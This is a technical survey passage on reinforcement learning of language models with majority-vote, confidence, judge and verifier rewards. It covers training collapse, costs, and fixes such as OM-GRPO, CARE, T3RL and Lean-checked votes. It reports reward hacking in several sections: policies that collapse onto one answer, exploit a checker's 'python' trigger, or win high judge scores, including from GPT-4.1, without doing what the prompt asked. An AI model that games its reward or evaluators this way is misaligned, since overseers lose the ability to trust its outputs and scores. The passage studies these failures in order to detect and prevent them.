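Tied rewards probably also contribute to the stability. In 600 steps, the policy trains on each problem 600 times if there are 32 problems, but only about once if there are 16,384. With 32 problems, the vote reward quickly approached 1, so nearly all rollouts on each problem agreed. When all rollouts in a group agree, their rewards are tied and the group produces no update, so much of the run may have changed the policy very little. Counting the groups that still produced an update would show how much of the stability comes from tied rewards.

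Small training sets are normal in test-time training such as TTRL. He et al. trained the same model on the 40 problems of AMC 2023. Accuracy rose and then held steady, and accuracy on AIME 2024 also improved.

However, training can also collapse on small sets. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* reports final-checkpoint results for test-time training with five models on six benchmarks. Training collapsed in 11 of the 30 combinations with RENT's entropy reward, and in three each with TTRL and Co-rewarding. Two of TTRL's three collapses happened on AIME 2025, which has only 30 problems.

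The models in those two runs started with accuracies of 0.8% and 0.3%, so their accuracy could not fall far. With Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, almost every pseudo-label was wrong from the start, yet agreement among its rollouts climbed toward 100%, and accuracy ended at zero. TTRL reduced the same model's accuracy far more on 1,351 mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, from 39.5% to 10.9%, although the paper does not count this run as a collapse.

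Sampling more rollouts has mixed effects. On the 83 AMC problems used in that paper, 64 rollouts gave steadier labels and accuracy than 16. In the experiments by He and colleagues, raising the number from 8 to 32 made collapse happen sooner, probably because a larger vote reinforces the leading answer more consistently, whether it is right or wrong.

### Collapse as a test of the starting model

Some models collapse much later than others, and He and colleagues use this timing to predict how much a model would gain from gold rewards. Their *Model Collapse Step* is the step at which reward accuracy falls below 1% during majority-vote training. If a policy gives the same wrong answer in every rollout, its reward accuracy is zero, because each rollout gets a vote reward of 1 when the correct reward is 0.

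Across seven OLMo, Llama and Qwen models, those that collapsed later also gained more on AIME 2024 from one pass of training with gold rewards. Model Collapse Step predicted this gain at least as well as the gap between pass@256 and pass@1, a common measure of how much a model could still improve. It also works on multiple-choice questions, where pass@256 fails because enough guesses will always include the right answer.

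Models collapse sooner with smaller mini-batches, so the test takes less compute. With mini-batches of one, the seven models collapsed after 14, 19, 22, 112, 128, 172 and 195 steps. These runs generated about 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for training all seven models with gold rewards.

Those values form two clusters, with three models at 14 to 22 steps and four at 112 to 195. A strong correlation could therefore come mostly from the gap between the clusters, so the test may be less useful for choosing between similar models.

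He and colleagues also say the measure needs no reference answers, but their definition does need them, because reward accuracy compares the vote reward with the gold reward. A version without reference answers would have to track something else, such as the number of different answers in a batch, and its predictions would need separate testing.

### When every answer becomes 1

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Peek at the Answer*, tracked the answers a model gave during a majority-vote run. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the 7,500 MATH training problems, with eight rollouts per problem. By the end, nearly every answer was 1. Accuracy had fallen from 44.0% to 2.4%, which is about the share of problems whose correct answer is 1, while the mean training reward had risen from 1.354 to 1.996. The maximum reward appears to be 2, with one point for matching the majority answer and one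 for using the required format.

A policy in this state can hardly recover. Unanimous groups leave it unchanged, and any rollout that gives a different answer loses the vote, which makes that answer even rarer.

The reasoning can stay sound while the answer collapses. In one example, the policy correctly places the vertical asymptotes of a function at −2/3 and −1, adds them to get −5/3, and then gives 1 as its final answer. Consistent with this, the KL divergence from the starting model rose sharply during training on the answer tokens but much more slowly on the reasoning. Changing a token or two at the end of every response is an easy way to make rollouts agree, and repeatedly answering 1 is an example of the shared direction in Ding's theory.

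Other rewards led to different outcomes when Ye and colleagues extended training to ten passes. Co-rewarding drifted toward uncertain, high-entropy text. The reward they call self-certainty led to confident repetition, whereas in the experiments by He and colleagues, self-certainty declined slowly. These may be different rewards, because Ye and colleagues describe theirs as favoring responses with a high overall likelihood.

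On free text, the collapsed answer can be even simpler. Ye and colleagues trained a policy on WritingBench, a set of writing tasks, and rewarded low entropy in the final answer. The policy soon answered nearly every request with three dots.

### Leaving the answer out of the update

Ye and colleagues propose outcome-masked GRPO (OM-GRPO) as a remedy. It still computes the reward from the final answers but leaves the answer tokens out of the update. The policy can then increase its reward only by changing the surrounding text, which is mostly reasoning.

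OM-GRPO also uses a soft vote and adds extra votes that take little compute. For every ordered pair of the eight rollouts, the model reads both solutions and writes only a short final answer, which adds 56 votes to the original eight. The extra answers help set the rewards, but the policy does not train on them.

Several tests suggest that the mask prevents the collapse. When Ye and colleagues removed it and kept the other two changes, the collapse returned. They also tried weakening the update on answer tokens instead of removing it. Training stayed stable at 25% of the normal strength, but accuracy declined slowly at 50% and collapsed quickly at 75%.

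The problem is smaller with a stronger starting model but does not disappear. With Qwen3-14B-Base, majority voting raised accuracy on held-out MATH problems from 76.3% to a peak of 79.8%, but accuracy had fallen to 75.1% after ten passes. OM-GRPO peaked at 80.6% and finished at 80.3%.

Across nine benchmarks and three smaller models, OM-GRPO averaged 0.3 to 2.6 points higher than majority voting and 0.3 to 0.7 points lower than gold rewards. For rewards that collapsed late, Ye and colleagues reported the best checkpoint, which they chose using labeled validation problems. Without labels, OM-GRPO's advantage would therefore be larger than these averages suggest.

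Ye and colleagues also offer a proof that masking prevents collapse, but it is weaker than their experiments. It shows that the answer tokens receive no direct update, but a policy could still learn to end its reasoning with "so the answer is 1", which lies outside the mask. They reply that the KL penalty discourages changes to the reasoning, but one short sentence would add little to the penalty. The case for the method therefore rests on their runs, which showed no such shift in the reasoning.

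### Correct answers that lose the vote

A policy can lose correct answers well before its average accuracy falls. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) followed each problem separately through TTRL training. On AIME 2025 and MATH-500, across three models, they classed 21.6% of problems as degraded and only 0.7% as learned. The models already solved another 44.5% reliably.

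The figures for MATH-500 vary greatly between models:

| Model | Degraded | Learned | Accuracy before and after TTRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 53.8% | 0.2% | 43.9% to 52.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 13.8% | 0.6% | 77.2% to 81.0% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.8% | 0.4% | 52.9% to 89.1% |

Lin and colleagues say the degraded problems went from correct to incorrect, which cannot be true of all of them. If the Llama model had lost 53.8% of the problems completely, it could have scored at most 46.2% afterward, yet it scored 52.1%. It must have become less reliable on many of these problems without failing every time. "Learned" is a stricter category, covering only problems the model could not solve before, so the ratio of 31 to 1 overstates the damage.

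Still, some correct answers do disappear. On the MATH-500 problems where the Llama model got worse or was always wrong, Lin and colleagues found that the correct answer won about 58% of the votes early in training but almost never won in the last third. The late figure is partly a result of selection, because they chose the problems by their final results. The early figure is more informative, since it shows that a correct answer can lead the vote and still lose later. They call the early period, when the correct answer can still win, the *correct-answer extinction window*.

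Ye and colleagues found the same loss in another form when they trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with majority votes on the questions of five mathematics tests. Its single-rollout accuracy, averaged over the tests, rose from 27.6% to 33.2%, but its pass@k (with *k* between 4 and 16) fell from 46.3% to 37.0%. The paper averages the two metrics and describes the result as a fall in accuracy. The separate figures look more like sharpening, in which the model answers some questions more reliably but no longer produces correct answers to others. With OM-GRPO, accuracy rose to 34.2% and pass@k fell only to 44.0%.

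Lin and colleagues propose a warning sign that needs no labels, the *flip rate*, which is the share of problems whose majority answer changes from one step to the next. It tends to rise early in training and fall as the votes settle, before accuracy visibly drops. But votes also settle when the policy's answers converge on correct ones, so a falling flip rate does not by itself mean that accuracy will drop.

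Their method, TTRL-Guard, therefore also records whether two answers ever competed on a problem. It shrinks the reward while a problem's vote keeps flipping and gives a small reward to minority answers with at least a quarter of the votes, such as B in the earlier 4-3-1 split. It also skips some updates on problems where the vote was once contested and has since settled. For the Llama model, TTRL-Guard reduced the share of degraded problems from 60.2% to 28.0%. Average accuracy on four tests was 5.1 points higher than with TTRL for Llama, and 3.2 and 2.1 points higher for the two Qwen models. SCOPE, which weights votes by confidence, did slightly better on Llama.

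### Likelihood of the reference answer and of the policy's own text

A likelihood reward is easier to exploit when it scores text that the policy can change. A reference answer is fixed, so the policy can change only the reasoning before it. The known failures are therefore in the reasoning. It shrank almost to nothing on long answers in the runs by Kwiatkowski and colleagues, and it became repetitive in story-writing. The much longer runs by Tang and colleagues leveled off without collapsing. Few experiments have pushed a reference-likelihood reward as far as the intrinsic rewards above, so it is too early to conclude that it can't collapse.

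Rewarding a policy for the likelihood of its own text is a form of confidence reward. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, tested adding it to another reward. Their prompts combine a request with constraints that a program can check, such as a required format. The main reward is the share of constraints that the response meets.

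This reward also has a loophole, because the program does not check whether the response answers the request. Across five model configurations, training on it raised constraint satisfaction from 27.0% to 44.9% but lowered response quality, as rated by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, from 4.51 to 2.96 on a ten-point scale.

Yoon and colleagues then added a bonus for responses that the frozen starting model finds likely when it sees the request without the constraints. The bonus is 0.1 × exp(mean log-probability per token), and a response gets it only if it meets at least one constraint. The results for Qwen3-1.7B were:

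| Training | Constraints met | Quality | Mean log-probability | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| Program check | 41.4% | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| Program check and likelihood bonus | 36.8% | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |
| CALIF | 28.8% | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |

With the bonus, responses became very long and repetitive, and the share of distinct two-token sequences fell from 0.713 before training to 0.177. Quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91. Training with the program check alone lowered quality almost as much, to 2.16, but produced very short responses.

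The bonus had this effect even though it was small. It is about 0.02 at a log-probability of −1.50 and 0.05 at −0.68, whereas the reward for meeting all the constraints is 1. But when every rollout on a prompt meets the same number of constraints, only the bonus separates them, and GRPO scales it up to full strength, as it does with SCRL's entropy term. The experiment also shows that freezing the scorer is not enough to prevent this, since a frozen model also assigns high probability to repetitive text.

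CALIF, the method that Yoon and colleagues recommend, gives a fixed bonus to responses whose likelihood falls within a range. The limits of the range are the likelihoods of two responses that the starting model writes for each prompt, one with the constraints and one without. A response below the range loses only the bonus, but one above it gets no reward. CALIF preserved quality, but its gain in constraint satisfaction was much smaller. Without the upper limit, quality fell to 3.51 and the average length rose to 780 tokens.

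### Judges that policies learn to exploit

Learned judges fail in long training too, and the failure can be harder to see. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, studied this in March 2026 with an artificial standard of quality. They treated the verdicts of GPT-OSS-120B as the truth and proceeded as follows:

1. Have GPT-OSS-120B score about 164,000 responses from 0 to 9.
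2. Train smaller Qwen3 models to predict these scores. Some give a score directly. Others reason first, having learned to imitate GPT-OSS-120B's own reasoning.
3. Train Llama and Qwen policies for up to 1,200 steps with one of these smaller models as the judge.
4. Have GPT-OSS-120B score the policies' responses to 1,000 held-out prompts.

Policies trained with non-reasoning judges earned increasing rewards from those judges, while their scores from GPT-OSS-120B began to fall. Policies trained with reasoning judges scored very well with both their training judge and GPT-OSS-120B. Judge size did not explain the difference, since a Llama 3.1 8B policy did well with a reasoning judge of 4 billion parameters but showed severe reward hacking with a non-reasoning judge of 14 billion.

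Before policy training, the fine-tuned reasoning and non-reasoning judges differed only slightly in how well they agreed with GPT-OSS-120B on a fixed set of responses. Giving the non-reasoning judges a rubric written by GPT-OSS-120B did not close the gap between the resulting policies, but letting the reasoning judges reason for longer produced policies that scored higher.

However, when Liu and colleagues read the outputs, they found that the policies had learned a general way to win high scores without doing what the prompt asked. It worked on GPT-OSS-120B and on GPT-4.1, the judge in the Arena-Hard benchmark. On that benchmark, the Llama policy won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash and ranked above several stronger models. The judging prompt already contained a rule against responses designed to win high scores.

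The reasoning judges therefore led to reward hacking that the study's own standard of quality could not detect. One likely reason is that these judges had learned from GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning and shared its weaknesses, so a policy that exploited the judges could also exploit GPT-OSS-120B. Consistent with this, GPT-OSS-120B gave lower ratings to policies trained with judges that had not learned from its reasoning. The success against GPT-4.1 suggests that models from different training runs share some weaknesses, which also limits how far a panel of judges can be trusted to catch hacking.

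Process reward models, which score each step of a solution, can fail much faster. Gadetsky and colleagues trained policies with their unsupervised process reward model and with a supervised one trained on human step labels. With the supervised model, training collapsed in fewer than 50 iterations on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and after several hundred on the 1.5-billion-parameter version. With the unsupervised model, both policies completed training without signs of hacking, and the 7-billion-parameter policy reached 82.9% on MATH-500, compared with 80.1% with gold rewards.

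On the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, policies hacked both process reward models before training ended. The unsupervised model is therefore more robust in these tests but not immune, and the reason is still unclear. As with the judges above, a fixed test did not predict the hacking. When picking the best of eight solutions, the supervised model was 60.0% accurate and the unsupervised model was 60.1% accurate.

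Training was even less robust when Ye and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with each of three publicly available process reward models. All three runs collapsed within 30 to 40 steps, and accuracy on held-out MATH problems fell from about 53% to 2.2% in one run and to zero in the other two. Rewarding good reasoning steps is evidently no safer than rewarding agreement with a vote on the final answer if the policy can find steps that score well without being good.

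### Typical failures and how to detect them

The training reward can keep rising through every failure in this table, so detecting them takes a separate measurement.

| Reward | Typical failure | Measurement that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Loss of correct minority answers, then one answer for every problem | pass@k; number of different answers across problems |
| Self-certainty | Slow decline in accuracy | Accuracy on labeled held-out problems |
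| Token-level entropy or mean log-probability | Repeated text | Share of distinct word sequences |
| Sequence probability | Very short responses | Response length |
| Likelihood of the reference answer | Reasoning that shrinks or repeats itself | Length and variety of the reasoning |
| Likelihood of the policy's own text, added to a program check | Long, repetitive responses | Response length; share of distinct word sequences |
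| Program check of constraints | Responses that meet the constraints but neglect the request | Separate quality ratings for the request |
| Language-model judge | Responses that score well without doing what the prompt asked | People reading a sample of responses |
| Process reward model | Sudden loss of accuracy | Final-answer accuracy on labeled held-out problems |

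## Costs, and what a few labels or checks add

Training without a judge or an answer key saves money, though how much depends on the work each reward adds to a training step. A small amount of outside checking may recover most of what the cheaper rewards lose.

### One training step

The table assumes a training step with 256 prompts and 16 rollouts per prompt, or 4,096 rollouts in total. Every method has to sample these rollouts and update the policy on them, so the table lists only the model work that the reward adds. A forward pass only processes existing text, while a judge call also generates new text.

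| Reward | Added work | Second model? |
|---|---|---|
| Gold | None | No |
| Confidence | None | No |
| Majority vote over the 16 rollouts | None | No |
| Majority vote over 64 rollouts, as in TTRL | 12,288 more rollouts | No |
| Reference-likelihood (VeriFree) | 4,096 forward passes | No |
| RLPR, including its base score | 4,352 forward passes | No |
| CER | Up to 69,632 forward passes | No |
| Scalar reward model | 4,096 forward passes | Yes |
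| Verifier that compares answers | 4,096 judge calls | Yes |
| Five-criterion rubric, one criterion per call | 20,480 judge calls | Yes |
| Same rubric, up to three criteria per call | 8,192 judge calls | Yes |

Confidence rewards add almost no computation because training already computes the token probabilities. A reference-likelihood reward needs an extra forward pass because the reference answer replaces the policy's. A backward pass takes roughly twice the arithmetic of a forward pass, so sampling and updating together take about as much as four forward passes. The extra pass therefore adds about a quarter to the arithmetic, but less to the running time, because sampling is slow for the amount of arithmetic it does. On proofs, not having to generate an answer may save more than the extra pass adds.

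Real rubrics often have more than five criteria. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) counted 6 to 11 criteria per question in a sample from RaR-Science, with an average of 7.5. At that average, checking one criterion per call would take about 31,000 calls in this step.

The price of those calls varies widely. Plesner and colleagues graded HealthBench responses with several judges. Claude Opus 4.6, with one criterion per call, cost $133.20 per 1,000 responses, while Gemma 4 26B, an open-weight Google model, cost $0.45 with up to three criteria per call. At those rates, grading a step of 4,096 rollouts costs $546 with Opus or $1.84 with Gemma. Opus used only about four times as many tokens, so most of the difference comes from the price per token. On the researchers' own hardware, Gemma took about half a second per response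 on one H100 GPU, or 35 minutes for the whole step.

A second model also takes up memory. An 8-billion-parameter judge needs about 16 GB for its weights at the usual 16-bit precision. A frozen copy of the starting policy takes up memory too, but a recipe with a KL penalty already keeps one.

Trainers pay for reference answers and rubrics once per prompt, but for judging on every pass through the data. At the prices above, judging 16 rollouts costs $2.13 per prompt with Opus and less than a cent with Gemma. If an expert charged $5 for a reference answer, it would cost as much as between two and three passes of judging with Opus, or almost 700 with Gemma. A cheap judge therefore weakens the financial case for reference answers. But the best model-written rubrics that Gunjal and colleagues tested were written from reference answers, so a good rubric may require paying for a reference answer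 too.

### Calling a judge only when the rules reject

A hybrid verifier applies a rule checker to every answer and sends only the answers it rejects to a model. If the rules accepted 40% of the rollouts in the step above, the model would get about 2,460 calls instead of 4,096. *From Accuracy to Robustness* tested this design on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model as the second check. Training took 25.7% longer, and average accuracy on six mathematics tests rose from 55.0% to 57.3%.

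TinyV, which Gupta and Joshi cite, also runs a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier only after a rejection. It gained 2.6 to 2.8 points and added 6% to the time per step. The hybrid verifier's model generates long reasoning before its verdict, which may explain why it added more time.

Cai and colleagues needed even fewer calls. They sent about 10% of the answers that the rules rejected to a small verifier, used the results to estimate how often the rules reject correct answers, and adjusted the gradient to account for that rate. According to Gupta and Joshi, this raised a score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the false rejections depended on formatting, but the gain with real verifiers was only 1.2 to 2.8 points.

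A more accurate second check can make training worse. After *From Accuracy to Robustness* fine-tuned its small model for verification, the model recognized 62% of the correct answers that the rules had rejected, up from 49%. But the policy learned to exploit the fine-tuned model, and the policy's best checkpoint averaged only 55.6%.

### Small judges and self-judges

In *Grad2Reward*, Zhang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy with each of four judges. Its average score on four medical and scientific test sets was 44.6 with a frozen copy of itself as the judge, 45.2 with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, 44.7 with Llama 3.1 8B and 45.3 with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model also graded the tests, which should if anything have favored the policy trained with the largest judge, so the small gap is good evidence for self-judging in this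 setting.

Self-judging still takes one call per criterion. To assign token-level credit, Zhang and colleagues' algorithm runs a backward pass for every criterion a response meets, although they describe it as needing only one. With their method, the policy reached the same score as with ordinary GRPO in a little over half as many steps.

By contrast, when Plesner and colleagues had Qwen3 8B judge its own training on HealthBench, the model scored lower than it had before training. Training with Gemma 4 26B as the judge produced one of the best policies, even though the two judges' verdicts agreed with those of frontier models about equally well, with an F1 score of about 0.76 each on hard prompts.

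How trainers read a small model's verdict can matter more than its size. Xie and colleagues compared three ways of doing this on science questions, with GPT-4o's verdicts as the standard:

- let the model write a verdict
- compare the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as its next token
- feed its internal state at the last token into a small linear classifier, called a probe, which they trained on GPT-4o's verdicts

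| Judge | Written verdict | Yes/No probability | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.413 | 0.433 | 0.793 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.443 | 0.449 | 0.835 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.609 | 0.756 | 0.864 |

The figures are F1 scores averaged over the two verdicts. The comparison favors the probe, because only the probe had been trained on GPT-4o's verdicts. After the 1.7-billion-parameter model was fine-tuned on GPT-4o's verdicts, its written verdicts scored 0.708, so this training accounts for much of the probe's lead but not all of it.

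Xie and colleagues then used the 1.7-billion-parameter probe as the reward in GRPO. The policy's rubric score rose from 0.232 to 0.643, compared with 0.594 with an 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote out its verdicts. The larger judge took 10.7 times as long. A probe needs only one forward pass per criterion, and it gives a probability instead of a yes or no, so fewer rollouts tie. Training the probe required about 15,000 GPT-4o verdicts for 1,000 questions.

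### When a cheap verifier is good enough

In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (September 2026), Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 policies on medical, legal and financial prompts. On average, policies trained with Gemma 4 26B as the judge scored 1.0 point below those trained with the best judge in each comparison, and achieved 95% of the best judge's improvement over the untrained policy. Grading with Gemma cost 98.8% less than with the frontier models that marked the tests. Choosing the least expensive judge with at least 80% accuracy cost even less, but lost 2.7 points on average. On the mixed HealthBench test, this rule lost 6.2 points and achieved only 46% of the possible improvement.

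The researchers picked Gemma after seeing which judges trained the best policies, so a new project could not count on choosing as well. They also never trained a policy with the expensive frontier judges, so the cost comparison does not show that those judges would have trained equally good policies. The result supports trying inexpensive judges, but the failures of Qwen3 8B justify the cost of a short trial run.

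Whether a judge's errors are tolerable depends mostly on whether the policy can learn to trigger them, Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey. They describe experiments with four kinds of error:

- **Random errors.** Lv and colleagues (2025) flipped the rewards on 40% of questions. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without errors. Llama 3.1 8B was less robust and collapsed at 30%.
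- **Errors that the policy cannot exploit.** Unit tests that accepted some wrong programs inflated the training reward but left accuracy on held-out problems unchanged.
- **Wrong labels that match the model's own mistakes.** Zhu and Kang (2026) found a loss of 1.5 points when 10% of labels were wrong in this way and 9.8 points when all were. Wrong majority votes are errors of this kind.
- **Errors with a trigger that the policy can produce.** Egashira and colleagues (2026) used a checker that wrongly accepted responses with "python" in them. Accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a clean checker.

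A cheap verifier is therefore good enough if it makes only the first two kinds of error, at least with a robust model. An audit before training may miss the last kind, because the policy may not yet produce the outputs that trigger it.

### Labels for a chosen fifth of the problems

Instead of a judge, trainers can buy a few reference answers and rely on votes for the rest. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, tried this with a budget of 20% of the problems in each batch. A label is worth most where it would change the update most, which they measure as

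gap = ‖A_gold − A_vote‖

where each A is the list of advantages for the rollouts on one problem. In the earlier 4-3-1 split, the gap is 0 if A, the winner, is correct, 5.3 if B is correct, 4.7 if C is correct, and 2.8 if all three are wrong. The most valuable labels are thus for problems where the correct answer appeared but lost the vote. If no rollout is correct, a label produces no update, so dropping the problem works just as well as paying for one.

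Nobody can compute the gap without knowing the answer, so their method, CARE, predicts it:

1. Sample eight rollouts per problem and take the majority vote.
2. Use a small classifier to estimate whether each vote is right, from the model's internal states, the response lengths and the split of the answers. Keep the votes it trusts most, 10 to 25% of the batch, and scale their advantages by its confidence.
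3. Use another classifier to predict the gap on the remaining problems, and buy labels for those with the largest predicted gap.
4. Drop all other problems from the update, and train both classifiers on the new labels.

Labeling a random 20% of problems and using majority votes on the other 80% did not help. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy averaged 35.5% on six mathematics tests, compared with 36.5% for TTRL with no labels. The unlabeled problems still had wrong votes, and training still collapsed. Policies did better when Wang and colleagues trained them only on the randomly chosen labeled problems.

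Choosing better problems to label was not enough either. Selecting them by the true gap, which requires knowing all the answers, and using votes for the rest gave 39.5%. CARE reached 43.6% using only predicted gaps. At 1.7 billion parameters, selection by the true gap did no better than TTRL. Much of CARE's benefit must therefore come from leaving out doubtful votes.

Training the 4-billion-parameter model took 8.25% longer with CARE than with random selection. CARE was still faster than training with gold rewards (22.2 hours against 28.7) because the gold-trained policy wrote longer responses. CARE may need more labels than its budget suggests, because the budget applies to each of two passes through about 17,400 problems. If the second pass selected different problems from the first, CARE would need labels for up to 40% of the problems.

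### Votes checked by a program

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) introduces T3RL, which adds a check to TTRL's vote and needs no labels. A 1.5-billion-parameter coding model turns each rollout's calculations into a short Python program and runs it. If the output matches the rollout's answer, that rollout gets five votes instead of one. In the 4-3-1 split, one verified B rollout would give B seven votes against A's four.

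T3RL beat TTRL in all 15 combinations of five models and three mathematics tests, and raised each model's average across the tests by 1.5 to 2.9 points. The largest gain on a single test was on AIME 2024, where a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 15.8% with TTRL and 20.8% with T3RL, but that is only one and a half more problems out of 30.

Gupta and Joshi report that only 25 to 39% of the rollouts that passed the check were correct. The check can still help, because correct rollouts only need to pass more often than wrong ones, and the votes of unverified rollouts can outweigh a wrong one that passes. Counting only the verified rollouts was less reliable. A better check appears to help much more. On logic puzzles, where a solver tested the policy's solution against the rules, accuracy rose from 52.1% to 78.5%, while TTRL lowered it to 48.6%.

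With 64 rollouts per problem, checking added 61% to the tokens and about 25% to the time. Liao and colleagues also report that T3RL with 16 rollouts scored 20.0% on AIME 2024, against 15.8% for TTRL with 64, while using 60% fewer tokens. But they did not include TTRL with 16 rollouts in that comparison, so part of the saving may come from sampling less.

### A proof for the winning answer

A formal proof is a stricter check. *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The method translates the problem and the majority answer from eight rollouts into a Lean statement, then tries to prove it. If the proof succeeds, rollouts with that answer get a reward of 1 and the others get 0. Only the majority answer goes to Lean, so the step with 256 prompts needs 256 attempts, but each attempt requires a translation and a search for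 a proof.

Lean's checking is sound, but a valid proof of a mistranslated problem doesn't show that the answer to the original is correct. On the training problems, 84.5% of the answers that passed the gate were correct, compared with 75.9% of those a language-model judge accepted. But the gate accepted only 88.0% of the correct answers, while the judge accepted 96.1%.

When no proof is found, a fallback called ResZero ranks the losing answers by how common they are among themselves and slightly penalizes the winner. In the 4-3-1 split, the GRPO advantages are −0.02 for A, +0.84 for B and −2.42 for C, so the fallback has little effect on the unproved majority answer and reinforces the runner-up. If the four losing rollouts all gave different answers, only the small penalty would separate the rewards, and GRPO would scale that difference up to advantages of −1 for A and +1 for each of the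 others.

ResZero averaged 1.3 points more than giving no reward when the proof failed, but that difference is hard to trust. Another run in the same experiment rewarded the majority answer whether or not Lean proved it. By the paper's formula, this reward is the same as an ordinary majority vote, yet the run scored 34.2 on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, while the ordinary majority vote scored 41.4. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to rewarding unproved answers, but both runs do that. Unless the two differ in some other way, results can vary by several points between runs with the same reward.

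### How much of the gap to gold rewards closes

The table compares each scheme with a majority vote and with gold rewards. CARE's scores are averages over six mathematics tests, and the Lean gate's are averages over nine tests, including code and general knowledge.

| Scheme and model | Majority vote | With the scheme | Gold | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARE, Qwen3 1.7B | 23.2 | 25.7 | 26.7 | 71% |
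| CARE, Qwen3 4B | 32.0 | 37.1 | 41.1 | 55% |
| CARE, Qwen3 8B | 36.5 | 43.6 | 44.6 | 88% |
| CARE, Phi-4-mini | 26.3 | 30.1 | 30.1 | 100% |
| Lean gate, Qwen3 1.7B | 32.6 | 35.4 | 35.6 | 95% |
| Lean gate, Llama 3.2 3B | 30.9 | 31.9 | 31.5 | Over 100% |
| Lean gate, Qwen2.5 7B | 41.4 | 43.9 | 43.9 | 100% |

T3RL is missing because its baselines were the untrained models and TTRL, so nobody can say how much of the gap it closes.

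The percentages for the Lean gate are uncertain. For Llama, the whole gap is only 0.6 points. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the tie with gold rewards depends on MMLU-Pro, where the policy trained with the gate led by 4.9 points. On the five mathematics tests alone, that policy averaged 46.9, against 48.4 for gold rewards, which closes 72% of the gap. A separate measurement of single-rollout accuracy on the same tests reversed the order, with 48.1 for the gate and 46.6 for gold rewards.

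Occasional checks help less when a flawed reward stays in place between them. Egashira and colleagues replaced their flawed checker with a perfect one on some training steps. Gupta and Joshi report that using the perfect checker every tenth step was enough when the flaw had only stalled learning. Preventing collapse took a perfect check every second step, and even then the policy kept producing the trigger. CARE and the Lean gate probably need fewer checks because they also stop rewarding most of the answers they cannot confirm.
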